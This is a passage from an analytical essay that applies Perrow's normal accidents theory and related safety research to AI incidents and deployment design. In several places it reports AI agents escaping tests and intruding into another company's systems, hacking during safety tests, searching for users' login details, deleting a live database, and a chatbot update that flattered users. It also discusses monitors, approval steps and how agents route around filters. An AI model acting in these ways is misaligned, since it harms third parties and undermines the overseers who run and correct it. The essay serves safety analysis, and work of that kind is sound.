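Dhahran was not a normal accident, because one known fault led to an expected result. But a rule that excluded every accident with a knowable fix could exclude almost all of them, since nearly every part that contributes to an accident has a fix that somebody could have known about. Even Three Mile Island would be in doubt, given the valve's earlier failure and the engineer's memo. A known fix should count against a normal accident only if people also knew, or could easily have worked out, how the fault would combine with others.

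By this version of the rule, the Replit and Irregular cases are clearly not normal accidents. The Hugging Face case remains doubtful. OpenAI's staff knew about individual weaknesses and repaired some of them, but the people in charge of the repairs did not know how the agents were using those weaknesses.

*Machine Failing* blames such accidents on how armed forces buy software. Contractors often develop it in a fixed series of stages and hear from its users only near the end, when changes are expensive. The article objects that Perrow's followers look mainly at what happens after a system enters service. This is a little unfair to Perrow, who traced the misleading valve light to a cheap design decision. The proposed remedy, earlier and more frequent feedback from users, would not have prevented the problem with OpenAI's update, because OpenAI already had plenty of feedback from ChatGPT's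 users and gave it too much weight.

### Hopkins on Three Mile Island

Hopkins, who found Perrow's concepts too vague, re-examined Three Mile Island in 2001 and concluded that it was not a normal accident. He argued that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, were enough to explain the accident. The unheeded memo about the emergency water is strong evidence for this view. If Hopkins is right, Perrow's theory loses its founding case, and the Hugging Face intrusion would hardly qualify as a normal accident either.

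Perrow's best answer is that the reactor's builder had no settled knowledge to pass on, because its own experts disagreed about whether the memo's advice was safe. OpenAI faced no such dilemma on 27 June, because pausing a test would have been safe whether or not the alert was serious. Hopkins's explanation therefore fits OpenAI better than it fits Three Mile Island.

Hopkins's explanation, poor communication, does not fully account for what happened. The on-call staff had to judge how serious the alert was, and the agents' messages were in a service meant for software packages, where few people would think to look for a conversation. This complexity made the warning look minor to the staff who had it, and poor communication kept it from the people who needed it. Both explanations can be true, but Hopkins's suggests better reporting, while Perrow's suggests a design with fewer hidden connections.

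### Gradual acceptance of broken rules

A third explanation is that companies slowly get used to warning signs. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* identifies four mechanisms behind this. Under pressure to deliver, people who urge caution have to prove that something is unsafe. Past success looks like evidence of safety. The division of work keeps information from those who need it, and independent oversight weakens as regulators and companies grow closer. According to the paper, the same pattern occurred at Three Mile Island, where staff had spent years handling small anomalies informally instead of reporting them.

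OpenAI's behaviour fits some of this. When expert testers had doubts about the ChatGPT update, OpenAI gave more weight to good test results. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, the team that saw the first signs in May and the leaders who responded in July had different information. But overruling testers' doubts once is not a habit, and the staff who let the tests continue seem to have misunderstood the danger more than they had learned to accept it.

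Anthropic's cases provide better evidence. The company had already described milder forms of the same reckless behaviour and biased reasoning in the reports it publishes with new models. For example, one model had searched for users' login details during a task. Anthropic released the models anyway, and now admits the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. This is close to what the paper describes, because a known departure from good behaviour had become an expected item in a report.

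The paper uses Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as its historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. It acknowledges that these cases show how such habits lead to disaster, but not how often. Many organisations may tolerate similar lapses for years without an accident.

### Who investigates

Five cases are too few to show that normal accidents are rare in AI. Perrow guessed that 5% or 10% of accidents at nuclear plants are system accidents. If the same were true of AI and these cases were a random sample, the chance that none of them was a system accident would be 77% (0.95⁵) or 59% (0.9⁵). But the sample is not random, because the cases became known either because they were striking or because a company chose to look. Anthropic's first report covered three organisations, and neither of the two that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed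 the intrusion.

The last two rows of the table also concern tests in which the companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards, so these rows are better evidence about how AI companies run experiments than about the products their customers use.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies involved, a problem Perrow recognized. In *Normal Accidents*, he observed that investigators tend to blame operators, because blaming the design can lead to expensive changes and blaming management threatens the people in charge. An AI company may similarly find it convenient to blame a contractor's settings, or to call the incident a normal accident, which implies that nobody could have prevented it.

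In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. In September it withdrew that judgement and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its first search had also missed the fourth incident, so it searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The company deserves credit for correcting itself against its own interest, but outsiders could not have made the correction because they did not have the records.

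Basic facts of the Irregular cases are in dispute. Anthropic describes the internet access as a misconfiguration that neither side knew about. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the access was there to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Either account points to poor management, but the second describes a failure of planning, which is harder to excuse than a technical slip.

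The companies also chose when and how much to disclose. Irregular told all four in late July, and Google's case became public about seven weeks later. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report with OpenAI's short summary. OpenAI published a full technical report a month later. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose.

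METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, examined part of the Hugging Face case, but they could not query the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it. Anthropic agreed to give METR at least eight weeks and wide access to records, and to let employees share confidential information with it.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* goes further and recommends a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently of airlines and their regulator and publishes its findings in full. Perrow could challenge the official verdict on Three Mile Island largely because a presidential commission had questioned operators, designers and regulators in public. Outsiders do not yet have comparable evidence to challenge OpenAI's account.

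## Whether AI deployments can be made simpler and looser

An investigation prevents later accidents only if somebody can change the system. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* offers three options for systems that could kill hundreds of people at once: abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. Redesign is also an option for a shop's refund agent, which nobody would consider banning.

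Perrow suspected that many production processes had started out complex and tightly coupled, and that engineers had redesigned them as they gained experience, moving them to safer parts of the chart. For example, he considered the jet engine more linear than the piston engine.

### How air traffic control became looser

Perrow's main example is air traffic control, where separation rules and narrow routes meant that one pilot's mistake no longer put another aircraft in immediate danger.

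Leveson and colleagues explain that the design divides the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, so that one sector or phase can affect the next mainly when one controller hands an aircraft over to another. Different kinds of flying have their own airspace. The distance between aircraft gives controllers time to correct a mistake, and devices on board warn pilots who come too close to the ground or to another aircraft. The distance loosens coupling, and the sectors and controlled handovers reduce complexity, even if controllers make as many mistakes as before.

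Longer gaps between aircraft reduce capacity. A runway that takes one aircraft every three minutes handles 20 an hour, compared with 30 if the gap is two minutes. Leveson and colleagues reported in 2009 that the air traffic control system had hardly changed in 30 years, because nobody had managed to introduce new technology safely, and that the skies were heading for gridlock. Perrow describes a similar trade-off in nuclear power, where Canadian reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

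Perrow (1999) drew general advice from this in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*. He recommended splitting a complex, tightly coupled system into units, connecting them by links that somebody monitors, and accepting the inefficiency. This should be easier with AI than with a nuclear plant because, as Maas points out, people can configure AI in many more ways.

### Five measures for companies that use AI

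| Measure | Effect on the chart | Main cost | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval steps | Loosen coupling if people look | Staff time and waiting | Users accepted 97% of Claude Code's requests for single actions |
| Delays before irreversible actions | Loosen coupling | Slower service | Only about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so few need to wait |
| Staged release of updates | Loosens coupling, but adds complexity while two versions run | Later improvements and more testing | Trial users liked the version of ChatGPT that flattered them |
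| Narrower tool access | Reduces complexity, and often loosens coupling | More work for staff | Replit announced separate development and live databases after its agent deleted live data |
| A second provider | Loosens coupling but adds complexity | Two sets of instructions and tests | The ChatGPT and Claude outages of 23 November 2026 did not overlap |

An approval step helps only if the person approving would notice a bad request, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands the company had planted. Maas warns that the approver may end up mainly taking the blame, a role the researcher M. C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

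Companies can make human approval more meaningful by asking for it less often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds. Approving everything would take an employee more than eight hours. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, approving only those would take four minutes. But the company has to know which actions are irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi's review suggests that a quick classification makes many tools look more reversible than they are.

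A delay works even if nobody approves anything, as long as somebody can spot the mistake in the meantime. Holding refunds overnight mainly burdens a shop's customers, who wait longer for their money. It can also lead to duplicate refunds, because a customer who writes again that evening may reach an agent that sees no payment and orders another. To prevent this, the shop has to show its agent pending refunds as well as completed ones.

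Staged release means giving an update to a few users first, while the old version remains available. It takes time because rare faults may appear only after many conversations. Suppose an update makes a large retailer's assistant give a harmful answer in one conversation in 1,000, and the retailer has 100,000 conversations a day. A one-day trial on 1% of them has a 37% chance of missing the fault (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A three-day trial reduces that chance to 5% and would produce about three harmful answers. Releasing the update to everyone immediately would produce about 100 on the first day.

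A long trial is no use if people measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's trial of the flattering version of ChatGPT showed. A fault that reaches only some users can also be harder to recognise, as Anthropic found in August 2025. A company that rents its model can roll out an update in stages only if the provider keeps the old version running for a while.

Narrower tool access is the only one of the five measures that mainly reduces complexity. Removing web search and the expenses system from the manufacturer's email assistant leaves it with four tools and cuts the number of pairs that could interact from 15 to six. An essay on AIhub argues that when an AI deletes a live system, people tend to blame its "autonomous behavior" and overlook the permissions that humans gave it. The Replit case supports this, because the agent could not have deleted the live database without access to it.

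The nuclear industry applies the same idea physically. Some radioactive solutions can start a chain reaction if workers bring too much together. Managers can train and supervise the workers, but *System safety* (2018) points out that they can also store the solutions in containers that won't fit close together. Software permissions are easier to get wrong than containers, as OpenAI found when its supposedly separate test agents began to cooperate.

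### When safeguards cause accidents

Several of these measures add parts to a system, and Perrow thought added safety devices were a common source of accidents. Besides the Fermi reactor, *Normal Accidents* describes a Ranger spacecraft that reached the Moon without power because a short circuit in a safety device had drained its supplies. Leveson and colleagues add the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had a backup seal in its rocket joints. The main seal's failure led the backup to fail too, and confidence in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

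The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, developed this argument further. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. He identified three ways this could happen, and all of them could affect AI:

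- **Common-mode error:** an added part causes all the others to fail. For example, a company might send every agent's requests through one new safety filter, and a fault in the filter would then stop all the agents.
- **Social shirking:** people relax because they expect somebody else to catch the mistake. A programmer might skim a change because an automated reviewer has already passed it.
- **Overcompensation:** people take greater risks because they feel protected, for example by leaving an agent unattended for longer.

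Shirking can cancel the whole benefit of a second check. Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of an agent's bad changes. Two equally careful, independent reviewers would catch 96%. But if each relaxes and catches only 50%, together they catch 75%, so the company pays two reviewers to catch fewer bad changes than one careful reviewer would.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding more and more guards to a security system. Common-mode errors made the extra guards counterproductive. Shirking led to wasted effort and made the common-mode errors worse, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire.

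Bunn's *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* cites some evidence that extra security had unwanted side effects at certain American nuclear plants. But Bunn replies that such arguments show only that managers should think carefully about the number of guards, a point Sagan accepts. More guards could still bring a substantial benefit.

Maas applies the same argument to AI. Self-monitoring software, automatic shutdowns and tripwires are extra parts that can fail unnoticed or react in unexpected ways, and they can make the original fault harder to find.

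The recent evidence supports Bunn's moderate position. Claude Code's automatic check is a second model that makes its own mistakes and encourages longer unattended work, yet it stopped far more of the planted commands than people did. The risk also depends on what the safeguard does. Withholding a password from an agent adds almost no new interactions, but an agent that reverses other agents' repairs adds many, so engineers have to test it as part of the system it protects.

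### A second model as a backup

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles 400 refunds a day, and its provider's service is unavailable 0.3% of the time, or about 26 hours a year. If the shop adds a backup model from another provider to take over during outages, the backup would handle about 440 refunds a year. If it decides 5% of cases differently from the usual model, about 22 customers a year will get a different answer because they wrote during an outage.

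This tradeoff isn't worthwhile for refunds. Without the backup, the 440 customers would mostly have waited a few hours, and a queue can hold their requests that long without a second model. A backup may be more worthwhile for the shop's repair agent, because the shop could lose orders every hour the agent is down.

Switching from one model to the other creates problems that neither model has alone. The usual model might order a refund just before its service fails, so no confirmation appears in the conversation. The backup reads the conversation, finds no refund and orders another. Both models acted reasonably on the information they had, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. During a partial failure, when some requests still succeed, the software might also switch one customer back and forth between the models.

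The shop can prevent the double payment by setting its payment system to reject a second refund for the same order. This works whichever model is running, and staff don't have to understand either model. The other differences between the models take more effort to manage, because staff have to test every new instruction on both and use the backup regularly. The backup therefore moves the shop down the chart, towards looser coupling, but also to the right, towards greater complexity.

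### Central and local control

Perrow also thought that complex and tightly coupled systems need two incompatible kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move too fast for discussion and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Complexity requires local control, because only operators close to the equipment can make sense of several small, interacting failures. A nuclear plant's managers, for example, want operators to follow instructions immediately, but also to ignore the manual when it doesn't fit the problem. Perrow found no way to have both. Most risky systems leaned towards central control, which he thought designers and managers preferred anyway.

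An AI supervisor can use only the information in its records, even though it can monitor thousands of agents and react within a second. A supervisor for the manufacturer's email assistant could check every cancelled meeting without detecting that a contractor was already driving to the site.

Control is also divided between companies. The provider can repair a model for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did on 23 November 2026, but it cannot see what a wrong answer does inside each customer's business. The customer can see those effects but cannot repair the model. Control is divided further when different organisations' agents deal with each other, a situation Reid and colleagues analysed, so no single manager can decide who has authority.

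Leveson and colleagues describe a partial solution from aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. This works because the sailor can make only that one decision, and the result is almost always safe, since the aircraft climbs away over open sea with little traffic. Aborting a landing is riskier at busy airports, where pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway.

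Most AI agents are more like the carrier, because they can wait. A company could let any employee pause an agent but let only a few restart it or give it more tools. The repair agent is more like the busy airport. Stopping it after it has redirected the shop's traffic but before it has restarted the servers may leave the site worse off than before, so it needs planned stopping points.

Permission to stop is not enough if people don't use it. Under a rule to pause first and investigate afterwards, OpenAI's staff would not have had to judge the alert of 27 June 2026 before pausing, though false alarms would also have interrupted some harmless tests.

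### High reliability organisations

Other researchers believe that well-run organisations can manage hazardous systems safely. Partly in response to Perrow, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids with few accidents. According to *High reliability organizations*, they thought good organisation could make up for individual weaknesses. This would require leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, local authority to respond to danger, constant training and careful study of near misses.

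Dietterich took five traits from this research and turned them into proposals for AI.

| Trait | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | The AI looks for anomalies and near misses in its own work, its human team and its surroundings |
| Reluctance to simplify | Several different models reduce the risk from one model's errors |
| Sensitivity to operations | People can understand how the AI works and predict what it will do |
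| Commitment to resilience | The AI and its operators can improvise a new plan together |
| Flexible structure | The AI sends each problem to the person with the right expertise |

Dietterich also wanted AI systems to watch for complacency and overconfidence among staff and to halt operations when they found it. In most deployments this power would be fairly safe to grant because halting does little harm, as when a sailor aborts a landing on an aircraft carrier. His proposal to use several models now looks weaker because the leading models share many mistakes.

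Dietterich's most practical recommendation is to avoid using AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable. In 15 trials of face recognition at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms (about 91% of all alarms). Officers at such an event can check each alarm before they act, but an officer cannot do so when a body camera raises the alarm during a confrontation with someone who may be armed. In Perrow's terms, the same software is loosely coupled at the event and tightly coupled in the confrontation, so Dietterich's rule partly agrees with Perrow's theory.

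### The systems-engineering reply

Leveson and colleagues think both camps misunderstand why some hazardous systems are safe. Air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers are loosely coupled by design, so their good safety records are evidence for loose coupling as much as for good management. Dulac and colleagues add that these organisations have almost complete technical knowledge, which by definition rules out Perrow's kind of complexity. They contrast these organisations with the Space Shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that engineers had not fully resolved. Foundation models are more like the Shuttle than like air traffic control or peacetime carriers.

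Dulac and colleagues argue that simpler and looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. Designers also don't need to foresee every accident. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink, and a shop can cap its agent's daily refunds without knowing why the agent might pay out too much.

Leveson's group argues that both camps also confuse safety with reliability. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part had worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief, normal signal when they unfolded, and the software misread the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. A system can also be safe even if its parts are unreliable. For example, a mediocre refund agent with a $50 limit may be safer than an excellent one that can empty the shop's account.

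Their own method treats safety as a problem of control. Designers write down the conditions that must always hold, decide which person or device will enforce each one, and check that the enforcer gets accurate information. For the shop, one condition is that no order receives two refunds. The payment system enforces this condition, and a daily report shows whether the enforcement is working. Dobbe (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from this tradition in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, and argues that safety requires measures in technology, working practices and institutions together.

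The method suits hazards that people can name even if they cannot predict the cause. OpenAI could require its agents to stay off the internet without foreseeing that public documentation would influence them. The method is harder to apply to ChatGPT's flattery, because no simple device can check whether an answer encourages someone too much.

### The pressure to produce

Sagan applied both Perrow's theory and high reliability theory to the records of the American nuclear forces, and Perrow reports that Sagan found high reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and the military often failed to learn from accidents or drew counterproductive lessons, partly because groups within it protected their own interests. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the forces did better than anyone should have expected. He attributed the remaining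 problems to the inherent limits of organisational safety, not to incompetence.

This is a difficulty for systems engineers too, because an organisation has to choose a safer design and then keep it. Perrow points out that competition pushes companies to run their systems harder. A system accident can happen without this pressure, but the pressure produces more of the small failures that might interact. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a space station deadline, although its managers said that safety came first. Maas expects similar pressure in AI. Developers with a deadline may find it inconvenient to report an anomaly that looks minor, and companies may keep incidents private for fear of revealing how their systems work.

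Rushing may not save much time. Leveson's group built a mathematical model of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. In the model, attempts to speed up development made the design much less safe but shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo more work. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget, which surprised the managers. This was a simulation of one programme, but it suggests that managers can overestimate how much time and money safety takes.

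Perrow also saw that people can offset a safety improvement by taking more risks. When ski equipment and slopes improved, resorts advertised to beginners, who had accidents and ran into experienced skiers, so the number of accidents did not necessarily fall. AI companies and their customers can do the same by giving safer agents longer and riskier tasks. For example, a shop that holds refunds overnight will face pressure to shorten the hold once a rival starts paying within seconds.

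## Whether Perrow's advice to abandon applies to frontier AI

Perrow based his advice to abandon some technologies on a second chart, where he judged how many people a technology's system accidents could kill and how well people could manage without it. A place in the complex and tightly coupled corner of his first chart means only that a technology will eventually have such accidents. Perrow is often misread as wanting to give up every technology in that corner, but he recommended keeping chemical plants, which are in it, and making them safer.

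### Perrow's second chart

The horizontal axis of the second chart measures net catastrophic potential, which *Book Review Normal Accidents* describes as the combined potential for system accidents and component failure accidents. The vertical axis measures the cost of alternatives, or what society would pay or lose to get the same benefits another way. Perrow placed technologies on the chart and drew curves dividing them into three groups.

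| Group | Position on the chart | Perrow's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
| Restrict | Somewhat less potential, or costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low potential, costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highway safety |

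A technology's place on the first chart therefore affects only part of one axis on the second. A simple machine with linear interactions would be a candidate for abandonment if one broken bolt could kill a million people, while a university would not be a candidate however many surprises it produced.

Perrow gave different weight to four groups of victims: operators, users such as passengers, innocent bystanders, and future generations. When he estimated catastrophic potential, he ignored operators and treated an accident as catastrophic for users if it killed more than 100 of them. He cared most about bystanders and future generations, who are more numerous, get less in return for the risk and know less about it. *Normal Accidents*, the 1985 law-journal review, quotes his estimate that accidents with nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA could harm thousands or millions of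 these people. For chemical plants and ships with toxic cargoes, he expected hundreds.

By those estimates DNA research was about as dangerous as nuclear power, yet Perrow wanted to restrict it rather than abandon it, because the possible benefits justified some risk. DNA research is the closest precedent on his chart for frontier AI because in 1984 its worst possible accident, involving engineered organisms, was frightening but unproven, and most of its benefits were still to come.

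Perrow called his balancing of costs and dangers "impressionistic", and better engineering data would not remove the judgement involved. Dulac and colleagues use Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-scientific" for the question of acceptable risk. Scientists can inform the answer, but it also depends on moral and political views.

Perrow's wording changed over the years. CAIDA, an internet research centre, reproduces the closing passage of the book's 1999 edition, which recommends abandoning some systems, redesigning others whatever the short-run cost, and regulating others even if regulation is imperfect. *Accidents, Normal* adds the option of scaling a system back sharply, which would let a society keep AI but use less of it, or use it in fewer places. Bianchi and colleagues reduce Perrow's advice to abandoning some technologies and redesigning others. That leaves out restriction, which suits several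 of the most disputed uses of AI.

### Why most accidents do not become catastrophes

Hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal, some for decades, but only one such disaster has happened. Perrow concluded that it is hard to have a catastrophe because many conditions must coincide. There must be a large amount of toxic or explosive material, and the wind must blow the wrong way or a spark must reach it. People must live nearby in houses that let the gas in, they must get no warning, and the emergency response must be poor.

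Many people may survive an accident if one of the conditions for a catastrophe is missing. In 1974 an explosion devastated a chemical plant at Flixborough in England and part of the nearby town. It killed 28 people, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were at the plant and most of the townspeople were out shopping. In Florida, a vapour cloud that could have destroyed a suburb did not explode because it formed at night, when no cars were around to ignite it.

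After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None became a catastrophe, but 17 releases are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each had a 16% chance of becoming a disaster, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them did (0.84¹⁷), so the record rules out little more than a very high risk per release.

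AI accidents also need coincidences to become disasters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their test and entered another company's systems, but those systems stored AI models and data rather than controlling a toxic chemical like chlorine. For an agent's mistake to kill hundreds of people, the agent would need access to something dangerous, and the people and devices around it would also have to fail.

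A catastrophe requires a flaw to coincide with other conditions, but this is less reassuring for frontier AI than Perrow found it for chemical plants. A widely used model is applied in thousands of different situations, so a flaw in it has many chances to coincide with those conditions. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000 in each situation, 10,000 independent situations give a 63% chance of at least one.

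The other reason is that an AI agent with a goal may bring about some of the conditions for a disaster, whereas wind blows toward a town only by chance. The agent can search for a password it lacks or try another route when a filter blocks the first, so the conditions are no longer independent coincidences. The central dispute about misalignment is how far future AI systems would do this against their developers' wishes, and Perrow's theory doesn't address that question.

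### Nuclear power as a test of the advice

Perrow's plainest recommendation was to abandon nuclear power, and we can now check it against more than 40 years of experience. In 1984 Perrow wrote that there had been no catastrophes because the industry had so little operating experience. By the time of Three Mile Island, reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), fewer than 35 of them in reactors as large as the one there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also pessimistic. According to the 1985 review, it put the chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005 at 50% or more.

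No American nuclear plant has had a catastrophe. The world's reactors have run for more than 15,000 reactor-years since Perrow's book appeared, with two catastrophes, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Perrow was right to expect catastrophes, but he denied that Chernobyl was a normal accident and was inconsistent about Fukushima, so the record supports his prediction of catastrophes better than his explanation of them.

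Many of the failings at Fukushima were ordinary. Perrow (2011) lists them in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, written three weeks after the accident. The engineers had planned for waves of up to 10.5 feet and thought a 13-foot cliff would protect the plant, but the wave was between 30 and 46 feet high. The emergency generators were reportedly in a basement that could flood. Six reactors shared the site, so a loss of power was a common-mode failure, which the owner could have avoided by spreading the reactors out at a small cost.

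Perrow blamed the habit of judging risks only by their probability. A former director of the plant had said that the thought of a tsunami never crossed his mind because there was no precedent. Perrow preferred what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking, which starts from the worst that could happen.

In April 2011 Perrow was mainly asking for more caution with existing plants. By November, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), he had concluded that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist" because no amount of effort can make them safe. He argues that design errors, weak regulation and ignored warnings will always be with us, so we have to judge whether a system should exist by the size of the harm it could cause. The article's summary presents Fukushima as the kind of unpredictable, cascading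 disaster that normal accidents cause, but its opening calls the disaster commonplace, even prosaic, and his 2012 essay does not count it as a normal accident.

The number of deaths gives a different picture. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated that radiation from Chernobyl could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Japan has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima and more than 2,000 to the effects of the evacuation. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour of electricity:

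| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

A large power station produces about eight terawatt-hours a year. At these rates, a coal station of that size would cause about 200 deaths a year, and a nuclear one would cause one death every four years. The nuclear figure depends on how many people Chernobyl killed, and some critics of the official estimate put the number as high as 60,000. Spread over the roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours that nuclear plants have generated, 60,000 deaths would add only 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, about a fortieth of coal's rate. The coal figure comes from older European plants, so it is too high for the cleanest modern ones.

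Germany shows what can happen when a country follows Perrow's advice. It closed several reactors soon after Fukushima and replaced much of their output with coal power. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the switch was causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution.

Perrow had left such deaths out of his analysis. As the Ohio summary explains, pollution is diffuse and happens by design, so it is not an accident. The 1985 review called this a serious weakness and quoted Perrow's hope that solar power or "safe coal-fired plants" could replace reactors. He conceded that giving up nuclear power would seriously disrupt the economy, but he did not count the deaths its replacement would cause.

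Perrow has a partial defence, because he objected to treating all deaths alike. Fifty deaths in a town of 100 may destroy the town, while 50 traffic deaths spread across a state leave their communities intact. A death count also leaves out the roughly 350,000 people whom Chernobyl forced from their homes. In polling research that he discusses, experts rated risks mostly by the number of deaths, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and future generations, and was not obviously wrong to do so.

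Perrow also argued, following his colleague John Downer, that there are too few reactors, of too many designs, for their safety record to mean much. That is a fair point about the worst possible accident, but coal causes deaths every year. If coal replaced all the world's nuclear electricity, about 2,600 terawatt-hours a year, it would cause about 64,000 deaths a year at the rate above. Nuclear accidents would have to become far worse than they have been to match that.

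So the advice to abandon nuclear power was probably wrong for any country that would burn coal instead. It is easier to defend today because wind and solar power have become much cheaper and are about as safe as nuclear. That change moved nuclear power down the second chart, even though the reactors stayed the same. Anyone who proposes giving up a use of AI should name its replacement and count the ordinary harm that replacement does.

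### Four uses of AI on the second chart

AI has no single place on the second chart because its worst possible accident and its best substitute depend on how it is used.

| Use | Catastrophic potential | Cost of alternatives | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | Low | Low to middle | Tolerate and improve |
| Agent running live infrastructure | Middle to high | Middle, and rising | Restrict |
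| AI that decides on nuclear launches | Extremely high | Low | Abandon |
| Superintelligent AI | Unknown, possibly total | Disputed | Abandon, if people could not control it |

The writing assistant's placement rests on the judgement that a bad draft does harm only if a person uses it. Somebody may send a foolish letter or publish a false claim, but even hundreds of such mistakes do not add up to a disaster. People could do without the assistant fairly easily, but there is no reason to make them. This judgement covers only accidents. If the same model could help somebody make a weapon, that misuse would need a separate assessment.

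Suppose an agent balances an electricity grid and can disconnect whole districts. A long blackout in winter could kill hundreds of people, many of them bystanders in Perrow's sense. For now, human operators and conventional software can do the job, so restricting the agent would sacrifice only modest benefits. Placing it in Perrow's "restrict" category assumes that operators could restore the grid before many people died and that they still know how to run it. If the agent could damage the grid beyond quick repair, the case for abandoning this use would be strong. If it only recommended actions, the grid company could reasonably tolerate it.

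*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes this middle position, based on Perrow's theory. Drawing on Maas's account of normal AI accidents, it suggests limiting AI's integration into functions that society depends on and restricting its autonomy or speed. It also recommends more research on explaining what models do. The first two measures reduce the harm an accident could cause even if the research fails.

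The best argument for using AI in nuclear command is the shortage of time. A missile from a submarine could arrive within about 15 minutes, and software might sort the data from satellites and radar faster than tired officers. That supports using AI as an additional check on a warning, but not letting it decide whether to launch, because officers can already make that decision and a mistake could kill millions. When a faulty 46-cent chip caused a false warning of incoming missiles, people prevented disaster by checking the warning against other sources.

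According to Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Perrow thought nuclear weapon systems were so prone to failure that a full catastrophe was less likely, because too few of their parts would work. AI that made every part more reliable would weaken that protection.

This is also the easiest of the four uses to give up. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that designing a hazard out is better than controlling it, and that AI research pays too little attention to this. Leaving the model unconnected to the launch system designs the hazard out. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perrow wanted countries to abandon the weapons themselves, but they can give up this use of AI without doing that.

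**Superintelligent AI** means AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. We can't tell from accident records whether people could control it. If they could not, it might kill everyone, including all of Perrow's bystanders and future generations, and no technology would be further to the right on the chart. If they could, the main dangers would be misuse and ordinary accidents.

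The cost of alternatives is just as uncertain. Nobody depends on superintelligence yet, and existing AI already provides some of the benefits people hope to get from it. But about 60 million people die each year, and if superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean six million more deaths. With a world population of about eight billion, the delay would save that many lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points (six million divided by eight billion).

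That threshold is very low, and it ignores future generations, whom Perrow would have counted. Somebody who thinks a year of safety research could cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4% should clearly prefer to wait, but not somebody who thinks the risk is practically zero. Nobody has a good way to measure the risk or how much research would reduce it.

### How dependence raises the cost of giving AI up

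AI's position changes fastest on the vertical axis. A company with 20 employees might answer 1,000 customer requests a day, 50 for each person. In the first week after it installs an agent, it could switch the agent off and lose nothing. A year later, only four of those employees may be left, able to answer 200 requests a day. If the company then switches the agent off and needs 60 working days to hire and train replacements, 48,000 requests will go unanswered. The agent is as dangerous as it was in the first week, but giving it up would now be much more disruptive.

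Dependence of this kind can move a technology from the abandon group to the restrict group, and then to the tolerate group, without making it any safer, because Perrow weighs danger against the cost of alternatives. A society that follows his chart could therefore come to tolerate a technology it would have rejected a few years earlier.

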